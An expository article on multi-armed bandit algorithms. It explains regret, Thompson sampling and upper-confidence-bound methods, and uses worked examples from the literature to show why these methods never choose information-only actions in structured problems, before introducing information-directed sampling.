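# Why Thompson Sampling and Upper-Confidence Methods Neglect Information-Only Actions, and How the Time Horizon Should Change Exploration

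## Learning while earning: regret, Thompson sampling and confidence bounds

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker picks one of a fixed set of options in each round and collects a reward whose average size depends on the option and is unknown at the start. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists applications that include which drug a doctor prescribes, which headline a news site shows and which price a shop charges. The decision-maker usually learns how good an option is by choosing it, which uses rounds that could have gone to an option that already looks good. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

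Some options cannot be the best choice, but trying one reveals which other option is. Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods, the two most popular approaches to bandit problems, don't try such options. How much reward they lose as a result depends a good deal on how many rounds are left.

### Rounds, rewards and regret

The options are actions, or arms in the slot-machine vocabulary. The total number of rounds, T, is the horizon, and the rounds still to come make up the remaining horizon. Regret is the reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always playing the best action. Write M for the average reward of the best action and m(t) for the average reward of the action that the decision-maker plays in round t. Then

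R(T) = [M − m(1)] + [M − m(2)] + … + [M − m(T)].

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.5, and each head is worth 1. Someone who flips the worse coin in 30 of 100 rounds has a regret of 30 × 0.1 = 3 heads, regardless of how those 30 flips land.

If a method keeps playing a worse action at a steady rate, its regret grows in proportion to T. A method that learns can do far better, but Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that if a method does well on every problem of a given kind, its regret must in the long run grow at least as fast as a constant times log T. The constant is larger when the actions are harder to tell apart.

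The decision-maker starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned to the unknown facts before any observation. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the observations so far. For a coin, a common prior treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads and k tails, the posterior for the chance of heads is a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and k + 1. Its mean is (h + 1)/(h + k + 2), and it narrows as the flips accumulate. Slivkins proves that the posterior depends only on the record of actions and outcomes, not on the order of the rounds or the method that chose the actions.

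For a given prior and horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy is the plan with the highest expected total reward. Russo and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that computing or even storing this policy is generally infeasible, which is why researchers are interested in simple rules.

The simplest rule, greedy, plays whichever action has the highest estimated reward, and it can get stuck on a worse action. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated three actions with success chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. If the 0.7 action succeeds in its first two rounds, its estimate rises while the other two stay at 0.5, and the greedy rule may never try them. The greedy rule often failed to settle on the best action in these simulations, while Thompson sampling was playing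 it by the final round in the vast majority of runs.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, replaces the greedy rule's estimate with a random draw. In each round the decision-maker

1. draws one complete model of the problem from the posterior, which for simple bandits means one value for the average reward of every action;
2. plays the action that would be best if that model were true;
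3. observes the outcome and updates the posterior.

For a coin, Thompson sampling draws a plausible chance of heads, not a simulated flip. Russo and colleagues take care to prevent this common confusion.

The procedure plays each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. Slivkins gives the short proof. Sort all possible models into groups according to which action is best in each, assuming no ties. The rule plays action a when the draw lands in a's group and at no other time. Since the draw comes from the posterior, the chance of landing there is the posterior probability of that group:

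P(play a | record) = P(the drawn model has a as its best action | record) = P(a is best | record).

So the rule automatically stops playing actions that are very unlikely to be the best. In another example from the tutorial, the decision-maker has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third have similar averages, but the third gets nearly a fifth of the plays because, after only five trials, it could still be better than the first.

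### Upper confidence bounds

Upper-confidence methods need no random draw. They assign each action an upper confidence bound (UCB), the highest average reward that the action could plausibly have in the light of the data, and they play the action whose bound is highest. The standard version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced for rewards between 0 and 1. It plays every action once, and from then on it plays the action with the largest value of

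average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of rounds that went to this action, and ln is the natural logarithm. An action can come out on top because it has paid well or because it has had few plays. The square root shrinks as n grows, but ln t keeps creeping up, so an action that has waited long enough gets another look.

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 always stays below a bound that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, but this bound can be very loose early on. For two coins whose chances of heads differ by 0.1, the bound is about 921 lost heads after 100,000 flips, whereas always flipping the worse coin would lose 10,000. After 1,000 flips the bound is about 553, which guarantees nothing because always flipping the worse coin would lose only 100.

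The formula does not include the horizon, T. Slivkins's textbook version has ln T instead of ln t, so the decision-maker must know T to use it, but T enters only through its logarithm.

### One round on two coins

Suppose coin A has landed heads in 3 of 4 flips and coin B in 1 of 2, with the flat prior for both.

| | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Average so far | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Posterior mean | 0.67 | 0.50 |
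| Probability of being the better coin | 5/7 (0.71) | 2/7 (0.29) |
| UCB1 bound at t = 6 | 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70 | 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84 |

Under Thompson sampling, the decision-maker draws a chance of heads for each coin. If the draws are 0.58 for A and 0.66 for B, the next flip goes to B. If this round were repeated many times, B would get two flips in seven. UCB1 always picks B here, because B has been flipped only twice and A four times, so B's chance of heads is more uncertain. Both bounds exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, because the square-root term outweighs the average when the counts are this small. This doesn't affect the choice, since UCB1 only compares the bounds with each other.

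If B now lands tails, its probability of being the better coin drops from 2/7 to 1/6. Its bound drops to 1.47 while A's rises slightly to 1.74, so UCB1 flips A next. If B lands heads instead, its probability rises to about 0.40 and its bound is 1.81, so UCB1 flips B again.

Thompson's idea is the older of the two by half a century. William R. Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments, and academics largely ignored it for decades. According to *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the statistician, Robbins showed in 1952 that with two arms it is enough, in the long run, to play the arm that looks better so far, except in a sparse, preset series of rounds that go to the less-tried arm. Lai and Robbins built rules on upper confidence bounds in 1985. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides by Cesa-Bianchi, credits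 the simple formula above to Rajeev Agrawal's work of 1995, and a proof that holds for every number of rounds followed in 2002. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that Thompson sampling achieves logarithmic regret.

### When one action informs about another

Coins A and B are independent, so flipping B gives no information about A, and the decision-maker can update beliefs about each separately. In a structured bandit, the outcome of one action also gives information about the rewards of others. For example, a customer who buys an app at ten dollars would also have bought it at eight, so one sale is evidence about several prices. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter who must choose among 184,756 routes to work. The commuter cannot try them all, but each trip gives travel times for the roads along it, which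 many other routes share.

UCB1 estimates each action's reward only from that action's own record, so it ignores what one action's results reveal about the others. Upper-confidence methods for structured problems instead compute every bound from all the data. Thompson sampling needs no change, because its first step already draws from the posterior for the whole problem.

### Measuring what an outcome teaches

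Imagine a patient with a lasting allergy who can take one of four tablets each month. Exactly one of them works, each is equally likely to be the one, and a month's trial settles the matter for that tablet. The standard measure of the patient's uncertainty is entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each action is the best, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in units of bits. Four equal probabilities give 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find one item among four. The information gain of an action is the expected fall in this entropy after one more observation. Russo and Van Roy build a method of choosing actions on it, by weighing it against expected regret.

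Trying a tablet has a one-in-four chance of ending the search. If it fails, three tablets remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected entropy therefore falls from 2 bits to 1.19, a gain of 0.81. A blood test that identifies the right tablet gains the full 2 bits. Finding out why the other three fail would gain nothing, because it doesn't affect which tablet to take.

The gain is an average over outcomes, and a single outcome can increase the entropy. In the position shown in the table, one more flip of coin B gains about 0.05 bits, but if it lands heads, the entropy rises from 0.86 bits to 0.97 because the two coins now look more evenly matched.

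The tablets are candidate actions, meaning that each has some chance of being the best action given current beliefs. Suppose the blood test takes the place of a month's tablet and its fee is worth a fifth of a month's relief. The test then has no chance of being the best action, because taking whichever tablet works is always better. It is an information-only action, one that has no chance of being the best but whose outcome gives information about which action is. Such an action may earn some reward, as long as another action earns more in every possible case.

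Whether an action is a candidate depends on what the decision-maker currently believes. A tablet that fails its trial stops being a candidate at once, but the coins always remain candidates because a beta posterior leaves each of them some chance, however small, of being better.

Information-only actions exist only in structured bandits. When actions are independent, trying one that cannot be the best changes beliefs about that action alone, so it gives no information about which action is best. A decision-maker in that setting therefore loses no such information by ignoring actions that have no chance of being the best.

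The patient's problem does have structure, so the test can be worthwhile. Trying the tablets in turn wastes 0, 1, 2 or 3 months with equal probability, or 1.5 months on average. The test always uses up the equivalent of 1.2 months of relief, because it takes one month and its fee is equivalent to another 0.2. The test is therefore the better choice with a year ahead, but a pure loss with one month left, when there is no time to use the result. Thompson sampling never chooses the test in either situation, because the test has zero probability of being the best action. An upper-confidence method that uses the structure of the problem doesn't choose it either.

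## Why neither method picks an action that cannot be best

Both methods skipped the allergy patient's blood test, which had no chance of being the best action. They also skip every other information-only action, and the proof for each method takes a few lines.

### Two short proofs

Thompson sampling plays each action with its posterior probability of being the best, so it plays an information-only action with probability zero. This probability doesn't depend on what the action would reveal or how many rounds are left. If the action cannot be best under any model in the prior, its probability stays zero after any observation, because Bayes' rule only reweights the models that the prior allows.

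For upper confidence bounds, the proof needs a version of the method that uses the structure of the problem. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, introduced one under the name UCB-S. The decision-maker starts with a set of possible models, each of which gives an average reward for every action. In each round UCB-S

1. keeps the models that agree, within a margin of error, with the average rewards observed so far;
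2. gives each action a bound equal to the highest average reward that it has in any remaining model;
3. plays the action with the highest bound.

Let a be an information-only action with bound B(a), and let θ be a remaining model in which a earns exactly B(a). Since a isn't the best action in any remaining model, some other action b earns more than a under θ. The bound of b is at least what b earns under θ, so

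B(b) ≥ reward of b under θ > reward of a under θ = B(a),

and UCB-S plays b or an action with a still higher bound. If there are infinitely many models, it can happen that no single one attains the bound, and then a might tie with b. The proof still works if a falls short of the best action by at least some fixed amount in every model.

The two proofs have a condition each. Thompson sampling must draw from the exact posterior, and the upper-confidence method must use the known structure.

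UCB-S neglects more actions than the proof requires, including some that could be best. *A Novel Confidence-Based Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Tirinzoni, Lazaric and Restelli, 2020) describes a problem with three actions in which the second is best under some models, but earns less in those models than the first action earns in the true one. The second action's upper bound is therefore always below the first's, and UCB-S never tries it. A few trials of the second action would show that the third is not the best, but UCB-S has to play the third action many times to rule it out. Thompson sampling would sometimes play the second action, because it has some chance of being best.

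### When the information is free

Three examples from Russo and Van Roy show that the two methods skip informative actions even when the information is worth the reward given up to get it.

The first has K ordinary actions and one revealing action. Ordinary action number θ gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other ordinary actions give 0. Each number is equally likely to be θ. The revealing action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), so playing it once identifies θ. For example, a reward of 0.05 means that θ is 10. But this reward is never more than 1/2, so the revealing action cannot be the best one, and Thompson sampling and UCB never pick it. Instead, they try the ordinary actions one after another until one gives a reward of 1. With K = 100, this wastes 49.5 rounds on average, and the waste grows in proportion to K.

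The revealing action would have cost nothing extra. Its expected reward is the average of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on down to 1/(2K), which is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) / (2K).

An untested ordinary action has an expected reward of 1/K. The sum in brackets exceeds 2 when K is at least 4, so the revealing action then has the higher expected reward in the first round. With 100 ordinary actions, the revealing action's expected reward is 0.026 and an ordinary action's is 0.01. Even the greedy rule, which ignores information, would play the revealing action first and action θ from then on, with a total expected regret of less than 1. So the example proves that Thompson sampling and UCB can waste many rounds, but it is not evidence that a good method has to give up immediate expected reward to gain information. Russo and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived.

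They consider their second example more relevant to practice. It is the simplest case of a sparse linear model, in which only a few of many features affect the reward. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 features matters. In each round, the decision-maker picks a group of features of any size. If the group contains the right feature, the reward is 1 divided by the size of the group, and otherwise it is 0. The best action is to pick the right feature alone, for a reward of 1. A larger group never earns more than 1/2, so Thompson sampling and UCB test only single features. They may need as many as 1,024 trials, and on average they test 511.5 wrong features before finding the right one. Testing half of the remaining features each round takes only 10 rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

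Halving doesn't sacrifice expected reward either. If n features are still possible, a group of s of them contains the right one with probability s/n and then gives a reward of 1/s, so the expected reward is 1/n whatever the size of the group. The first halving and the first single guess both have an expected reward of 1/1,024. But the halving gains one bit of information, while the guess gains only about 0.011 bits. Over the whole search, halving has an expected regret of about 9. The greedy rule ranks the two equally here, so its performance depends on how it breaks ties.

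In the third example, a shop recommends m products at a time to the same customer, who belongs to one of n types. Each product suits one type. The customer gets a value of β from a suitable product and 0 from any other, plus random noise in each case. The customer then takes the product with the highest value and reports that value in a review. The shop's reward is the review divided by β. If the shop knew the type, it would offer m products for that type, because the highest value is likely to be larger when more of the products are suitable. A mixed assortment is always worse, so Thompson sampling and UCB only offer assortments for a single type.

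With 100 types, ten products at a time and very little noise compared with β, a shop that offers ten different types each round identifies the customer's type in at most 10 rounds. With single-type assortments, it can take 100. The mixed assortment is also ten times as likely to contain something suitable, so it earns more in the first round. When it does contain the right type, its reward is only about (ln m)/β below that of the best assortment, or 0.05 of a full reward if β is 50. Both methods ignore mixed assortments in every round because of this small shortfall.

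### A hint that costs something

In all three examples a decision-maker can get the information without giving up any immediate reward. The choice is harder when getting the information means giving up reward, as in the following small problem. There are 100 closed boxes. One of them gives a reward of 1 each time the decision-maker opens it, the other 99 give 0, and each box is equally likely to be the rewarding one. A further action, the hint, gives a reward of −5 and reveals which box is the rewarding one. Taking the hint adds 6 to the regret, because opening the rewarding box in that round would have earned 1, and there is no more regret after that.

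In the first round, each box has a posterior probability of 1/100 of being the best action, and the hint has a probability of zero, so Thompson sampling opens a box at random. If the box is empty, its probability drops to zero and the next draw is from the other 99. The number of empty boxes opened before the paying one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so Thompson sampling wastes 49.5 rounds on average, about eight times the regret of the hint. It does better than the hint only if the paying box is among the first six it opens, a 6% chance.

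UCB-S performs the same on average. It gives every unopened box a bound of 1, every box that turned out empty a bound of 0, and the hint a bound of −5. So it opens new boxes, in an order set by its tie-breaking rule, until it finds one that isn't empty.

The hint becomes less valuable as the search goes on. With n unopened boxes left, the search wastes another (n − 1)/2 rounds on average, which is more than 6 when n is greater than 13. Someone who has opened 50 empty boxes should still buy the hint if enough rounds remain to use it, but Thompson sampling never buys it.

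Thompson sampling and UCB-S would ignore the hint even if its reward were 0.99 instead of −5. The paying box would still earn more in every possible case, so the hint would still have no chance of being the best action. Both methods would keep opening boxes with an expected reward of 0.01 each, although the hint would give them 0.99 and reveal the paying box. The greedy rule would take the hint at 0.99. At −5 it doesn't, because a box has an expected reward of 0.01, so it wastes 49.5 rounds like the others. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about Thompson sampling and UCB using a "cheating code", a set of poor actions that together encode the number of the best one.

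### When a method plays the action anyway

In Lattimore and Munos's terms, UCB1 allows every combination of average rewards as a possible model, including combinations in which the hint is the best action. It buys the hint in its opening pass through all 101 actions, but it records only the reward of −5 and makes no use of the name. That pass has a regret of 105, of which 99 comes from the empty boxes and 6 from the hint. UCB1 then plays the paying box twice more and goes back to a box that was empty the first time. (The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the −5 affects only the hint's own score.)

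UCB-S can also play an information-only action by accident, because it picks an arbitrary action when the observed averages contradict every model in the set. Lattimore and Munos prove that such misleading averages become less likely as the rounds go on.

If Thompson sampling picks an action that cannot be best, the usual cause would be an approximate posterior. Complex models rarely allow an exact one. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved that even a small persistent error can make the method choose a worse action with a constant probability in every round. Their construction shifts some probability onto models in which that action is the better one. They also simulated two actions with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and found that posteriors with too much or too little spread led to more regret over 100 rounds than the exact posterior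 did.

The revealing action shows how an error of this kind could arise. Suppose a program stores a separate probability distribution for the reward of each action and loses the links between them. With 100 ordinary actions, it draws a 1 for each of them with probability 0.01 and a 0 otherwise. All 100 draws are 0 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The draw for the revealing action is always above 0, so in those cases it is the highest and the program plays that action. The mistake helps here, but the program would play an action that revealed nothing just as often if it had the same range of small rewards, because the value of the information still plays no part in the choice.

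Assuming that the informative action has no chance of being best keeps the proof short, but a small chance is almost as bad in practice. If the prior puts that chance at one in a thousand, Thompson sampling plays the action with probability one in a thousand, no matter how much the outcome would reveal.

### Actions that the data rule out

The hint, the revealing action and the groups of features have no chance of being best even before the first round. Observations can also rule out an action that starts as a candidate, as when a tablet fails its trial. Neither method then picks that action again, which is often harmless because retesting a failed tablet or reopening an empty box would reveal nothing new. It does harm if playing the action again would help distinguish the remaining models.

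Tirinzoni and colleagues construct such a case with four actions, of which the first is the best. UCB-S begins with the second action because it has the highest possible reward. The results rule out every model in which the fourth action is best, so UCB-S drops the fourth. Later it has to decide between two models that give the third action nearly the same reward, which takes many plays of that action. The fourth action would have distinguished these models in far fewer plays because its rewards in them are very different. The number of plays needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in reward, so a difference of 0.5 takes only a twenty-fifth as many plays as a difference of 0.1.

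Their own algorithm plays all the remaining candidates in turn instead of favouring the one with the highest bound, so in this example it collects the fourth action's information before dropping that action. But its initial candidates are only the actions that are best in at least one model, so it would never choose the hint.

An action that the data rule out is also less permanently excluded. When rewards are noisy, most actions remain candidates, as the two coins did, and Thompson sampling keeps playing the worse ones, but less and less often. UCB-S slowly widens its margins of error over time, so it can readmit a model it has discarded. Neither method can pick the hint, because it isn't the best action in any model.

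### Expected improvement

Another popular rule has the same weakness. Expected improvement is common in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of something that is expensive to test. Let V be the highest posterior mean reward of any action, and let f(a) be the true average reward of action a. The expected improvement of a is

E[max(f(a) − V, 0)],

the average amount by which a exceeds the current best estimate, where cases in which it falls short count as zero. The rule plays the action with the largest value. As Russo and Van Roy point out, an action scores nothing for what it reveals about others.

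In the hint example, V is 0.01 at the start. An unopened box has an expected improvement of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The hint always earns −5, so its expected improvement is zero. The rule therefore opens boxes, as Thompson sampling does. In the problem with 1,024 features, when n features are still possible, a group of s of them has an expected improvement of (1/n)(1 − s/n). This is largest for a single feature, so the rule guesses one feature at a time.

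Russo and Van Roy use the revealing action as an example and say that expected improvement cannot handle it properly. By their definition, this is true with up to 41 ordinary actions but not with more. The rule compares each action with V, the highest current estimate of any action's expected reward, rather than with the reward of 1 that the best action is certain to pay. With 100 ordinary actions, V is only 0.026. The revealing action pays more than that whenever θ is 19 or less, so its expected improvement is 0.0128, against 0.0097 for an ordinary action. The rule therefore plays the revealing action, but only because of the reward it might pay.

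New methods are still based on expected improvement. In *Delightful Exploration*, Osband (2026) proposes that a program mostly follow its usual policy and explore an action only if the action's expected improvement, multiplied by its surprisal, exceeds a fixed positive threshold. Surprisal measures how unlikely the usual policy is to choose the action. An action with no expected improvement can never pass this test. To support the use of expected improvement, Osband proves that when actions are independent, an action's expected improvement is at least as large as the expected rise in V from playing it once. This can fail badly in a structured problem, as when buying the hint raises V from 0.01 to 1 although the hint's expected improvement is zero.

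## The case for testing only actions that might be best

When actions are independent, there are no information-only actions such as the blood test or the hint, so trying an action that has no chance of being the best wastes a round. Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods avoid that waste.

The epsilon-greedy rule wastes tests on actions that have little chance of being the best. It usually plays the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. Russo and colleagues point out that in the earlier example of actions with 600, 400 and 2 successes, it tests the second action as often as the barely tried third, although the second is almost certainly not the best. Half of its exploration is wasted in that example, and the share rises with the number of such actions.

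### How many plays a worse action needs

Lai and Robbins's lower bound gives the least testing that independent actions require. It applies to consistent methods, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of the kind considered. This excludes rules such as "always flip coin A", which has no regret if A is the better coin and a great deal if it isn't. Suppose the best action succeeds with probability q and a worse one with probability p. In the long run, a consistent method must play the worse action at least

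ln T / D(p, q)

times on average, where

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one play of the worse action gives, on average, against its success probability being q. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.5, D is 0.0204, so the minimum is about 49 × ln T flips of the worse coin. When T is 100,000, that is about 564 flips and 56 lost heads, although the bound is exact only in the limit of large T.

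The proof compares two problems, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). In the first, the coins have chances of 0.6 and 0.5. In the second, the 0.5 coin's chance is raised to slightly above 0.6, making it the better coin. A consistent method must mostly flip the 0.6 coin in the first problem and the changed coin in the second, and only flips of the changed coin can tell the two problems apart. Wrongly giving up on that coin in the second problem causes regret proportional to T, so the probability of doing so must shrink almost as fast as 1/T. With n flips of the changed coin, the method can't push this probability much below e^(−nD). Setting that equal to 1/T gives n = ln T / D.

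Now suppose the decision-maker knows that the worse coin's chance cannot exceed 0.55. No permitted change to its chance makes it the better coin, so there is no second problem to rule out and the minimum number of flips is zero. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states a general form of the bound that covers this case, in which each action has its own class of possible reward distributions. So when actions are independent, good long-run performance never requires playing one that cannot be the best.

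Thompson sampling also tests the remaining actions no more than necessary in the long run, as Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved for binary rewards in *Thompson Sampling*. Their upper bound on its regret exceeds the leading term of the lower bound only by an arbitrarily small margin and by terms that grow more slowly than ln T. The hard part was to show that bad luck early on doesn't keep the method from playing the best action often enough. They proved that the probability of having played it only rarely by round t falls so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite.

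UCB1's guarantee is weaker. For the two coins, it allows more than 200 × ln T flips of the worse one, over four times the minimum. This weakness comes from UCB1's formula. Kaufmann and colleagues note that two other upper-confidence methods, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB, also reach the minimum.

### A thousand items to recommend

Russo and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated recommendation problem. In each round, a site shows a user an ordered list of 100 items out of 1,000. The user looks down the list and leaves after clicking the first attractive item, or leaves without clicking if there is none. Each item has an unknown chance of being attractive, about 2.4% on average. Regret is the expected number of clicks lost over 20,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 randomly generated problems.

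The upper-confidence method gives each item a bound and shows the 100 items with the highest bounds. Russo and colleagues multiplied the square-root term in the bound by a constant and tried twelve values, from 0 (the greedy rule) to 1 (UCB1). They repeated the experiment with a flat prior, which wrongly implies that the average item attracts half of all users, and with lists of 10 items chosen from 50.

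| Regret in lost clicks | 1,000 items | 1,000 items, flat prior | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 71.5 | 82.5 | 183.4 |
| UCB with the best constant | 115.3 | 101.6 | 159.6 |
| Greedy | 135.4 | 101.6 | 333.7 |
| UCB1 | 1,222.8 | 1,277.0 | 711.1 |

UCB1 does badly because it values a list as if all 100 items were as attractive as they could plausibly be, which is very unlikely. Thompson sampling draws a separate value for each item, so high and low draws partly cancel out.

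Tuning removes most of UCB1's loss, and with 50 items the tuned version beats Thompson sampling. But the best constant was 0.05 in the first experiment, 0 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and finding it required simulating the same problem over the same number of rounds. Thompson sampling needed no such search, and the wrong prior raised its regret by only 15%, which is good evidence that it is easy to use. The experiments provide no evidence about information-only actions, because this problem has none. The site learns about an item by showing it, and any list of 100 items could be the best.

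By 2017, according to Russo and colleagues, companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix had used Thompson sampling. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated the method using the open rates of messages in a real field run. With 30 AI-refined messages and 10 human-written ones, Thompson sampling had 66% less regret over 100,000 rounds than always sending the best human-written message. Some of that gain must come from having better messages to choose from. Compared with sending all the messages equally often, Thompson sampling's main benefit was that it lost less reward during the test, and it was hardly any better at identifying the best message.

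Thompson sampling isn't the best possible rule even for two independent actions. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) approximately computed the policy that minimises the sum of the squares of each round's expected regret. In a simulation with one action of known reward and one of unknown reward, this policy had substantially less regret than Thompson sampling. Either action might have been best, so the difference came from how often Thompson sampling played each one. The result is therefore not an argument against testing only actions that might be best.

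When several actions tie for best, Thompson sampling may also divide its rounds among them unpredictably, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals for their average rewards. Yan and Zhong (2026) proved in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* that widening the spread of the random draws fixes this with a small increase in regret.

### Guarantees for the worst case

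The logarithmic bound is a poor guide when actions are nearly tied. For coins with chances of 0.51 and 0.50, it comes to about 460 lost heads after 10,000 flips, but always flipping the worse coin would lose only 100. In such cases, *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) suggests using a guarantee that holds whatever the average rewards are. With K independent actions, the best possible guarantee of this kind grows like √(KT). In the hardest problems, average rewards differ by about √(K/T). When the differences are smaller, the method loses little reward even if it never finds the best action, and larger differences are easier to detect.

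Researchers have also worked out such guarantees for linear bandits, where trying one action gives information about others. Each action has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every action. The known rates, ignoring constants, are as follows.

| Method | Regret over T rounds | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | at least d√T | for some weights, when the actions form a sphere |
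| Upper-confidence methods | at most d√T ln T | linear problems in general |
| Thompson sampling, on average over its prior | at most d√(T ln T) | when the prior is correct |
| Thompson sampling with a widened posterior | at most d√d √T ln T | linear problems in general |
| Thompson sampling, unmodified | at most d√T ln T | when the set of actions is smoothly rounded |

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) confirms the average rate and improves its constants. Guarantees for every possible set of weights were harder to prove. The usual proof needs each draw to have a fixed chance of being optimistic, and researchers widened the posterior to ensure this. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the widened version can have regret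 of order d√d √T, so widening can actually increase regret by the extra factor of √d, which is 10 for 100 features.

In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) removed the factor for rounded sets of actions, such as a ball, without widening anything. The theory is still unsettled for generalised linear bandits, which include problems with yes-or-no rewards. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) reports that two earlier proofs of a sharper guarantee were flawed, and its own proof needs a warm-up phase.

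### A good rate and a large loss

A method can meet a worst-case guarantee and still lose far more than necessary on a particular problem. In the hint example, Thompson sampling has an average regret of 49.5, compared with 6 for taking the hint. That is still well within the guaranteed rate, since √(KT) is 316 for 100 actions and 1,000 rounds.

In linear problems the ratio can be as large as one likes. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism*, proved this with a family of problems that have only three actions. One member of the family has true weights of 1 and 0:

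| Action | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9999 and 0.0016 | 0.9999 |

Each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Playing A reveals the first weight but nothing about the second, and C would be better than A if the second weight were above 1/16. There are two ways to check:

- B measures the second weight directly. This takes about 512 × ln T plays, each of which loses 1.
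- Playing C and comparing it with A loses only 0.0001 per play. But the rewards are so close that it takes about 200 million × ln T plays, with a total loss of about 20,000 × ln T.

Using B loses 39 times less reward in the long run, but neither method plays it often enough. An upper-confidence method stops playing B once its bound falls below the reward of A, which takes roughly 8 × ln T plays with a confidence region of standard width. By then B is clearly worse than A, but its results haven't settled whether the second weight is below 1/16. Thompson sampling plays B too rarely because a draw in which B beats A becomes extremely unlikely. B could have been the best action at the start, but the data rule that out while B is still informative.

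Over 10 billion rounds, these long-run formulas give a regret of about 12,000 for a method that uses B properly and 460,000 for one that relies on C. The worst-case rate d√T ln T is about 4.6 million, so it allows both. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the hardest problems, so a method can meet it and still have much more regret than necessary on an easier one.

The loss also takes a very long time to appear. Playing C in every round loses 1 per 10,000 rounds, so for up to about 94 million rounds, even this would lose less than playing B 512 × ln T times. Lattimore and Szepesvári concede that one might question the practical relevance of long-run analysis, but consider it a useful first step.

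### The premise that fails

The proof of the Lai–Robbins bound assumes that only plays of the worse action can distinguish the two problems. This is false when actions inform about each other. The evidence then adds up over all actions. If a method plays action b on average n(b) times, and each play gives D(b) of evidence against the second problem, the requirement becomes

n(1) D(1) + n(2) D(2) + … ≥ ln T,

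approximately and in the long run. Any action whose outcomes differ between the two problems can supply the evidence, even if it cannot be the best in either. It may also be the cheapest source. The defence of Thompson sampling and UCB therefore needs a further premise in structured problems. Russo and colleagues put it as a condition for using Thompson sampling: the best way to learn which action is optimal must be to test the most promising ones.

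At worst, a promising action gives no information. Abeille and colleagues describe linear problems where Thompson sampling keeps playing such a "trap" action, and incurring regret, because it learns nothing from it. In *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020), Hamidi and Bayati constructed problems in which a wrong prior or noise model makes regret grow linearly for a number of rounds exponential in d. Rounded sets of actions avoid such traps.

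Promising actions can also reveal almost everything the learner needs to know about the others. *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film site that doesn't know a visitor's age but does know how much each age group likes each film. A high rating for *Frozen* suggests a young visitor, who will probably also like *Finding Nemo*. Gupta and colleagues call an action non-competitive if the best action's rewards are enough to show that the other action is worse. They adapted UCB and Thompson sampling to use what each action's rewards reveal about the others, and proved that the adapted versions play each non-competitive action only a limited number of times, however long the horizon. If every worse action is non-competitive, total regret stays below a fixed limit.

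The hint example meets this last condition, because a single payout of 1 identifies the best box. Thompson sampling's regret there is at most 99, even over a million rounds. But the method must first find the paying box, and the hint would make this search unnecessary.

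## The case for buying information at the lowest regret per bit

A method will choose an information-only action only if its selection rule accounts for what an action reveals. Information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy proposed to address the failures of Thompson sampling and UCB, weighs each action's expected regret in the current round against its information gain. It does this whether or not the action could be the best one, so it evaluates information-only actions in the same way as the rest.

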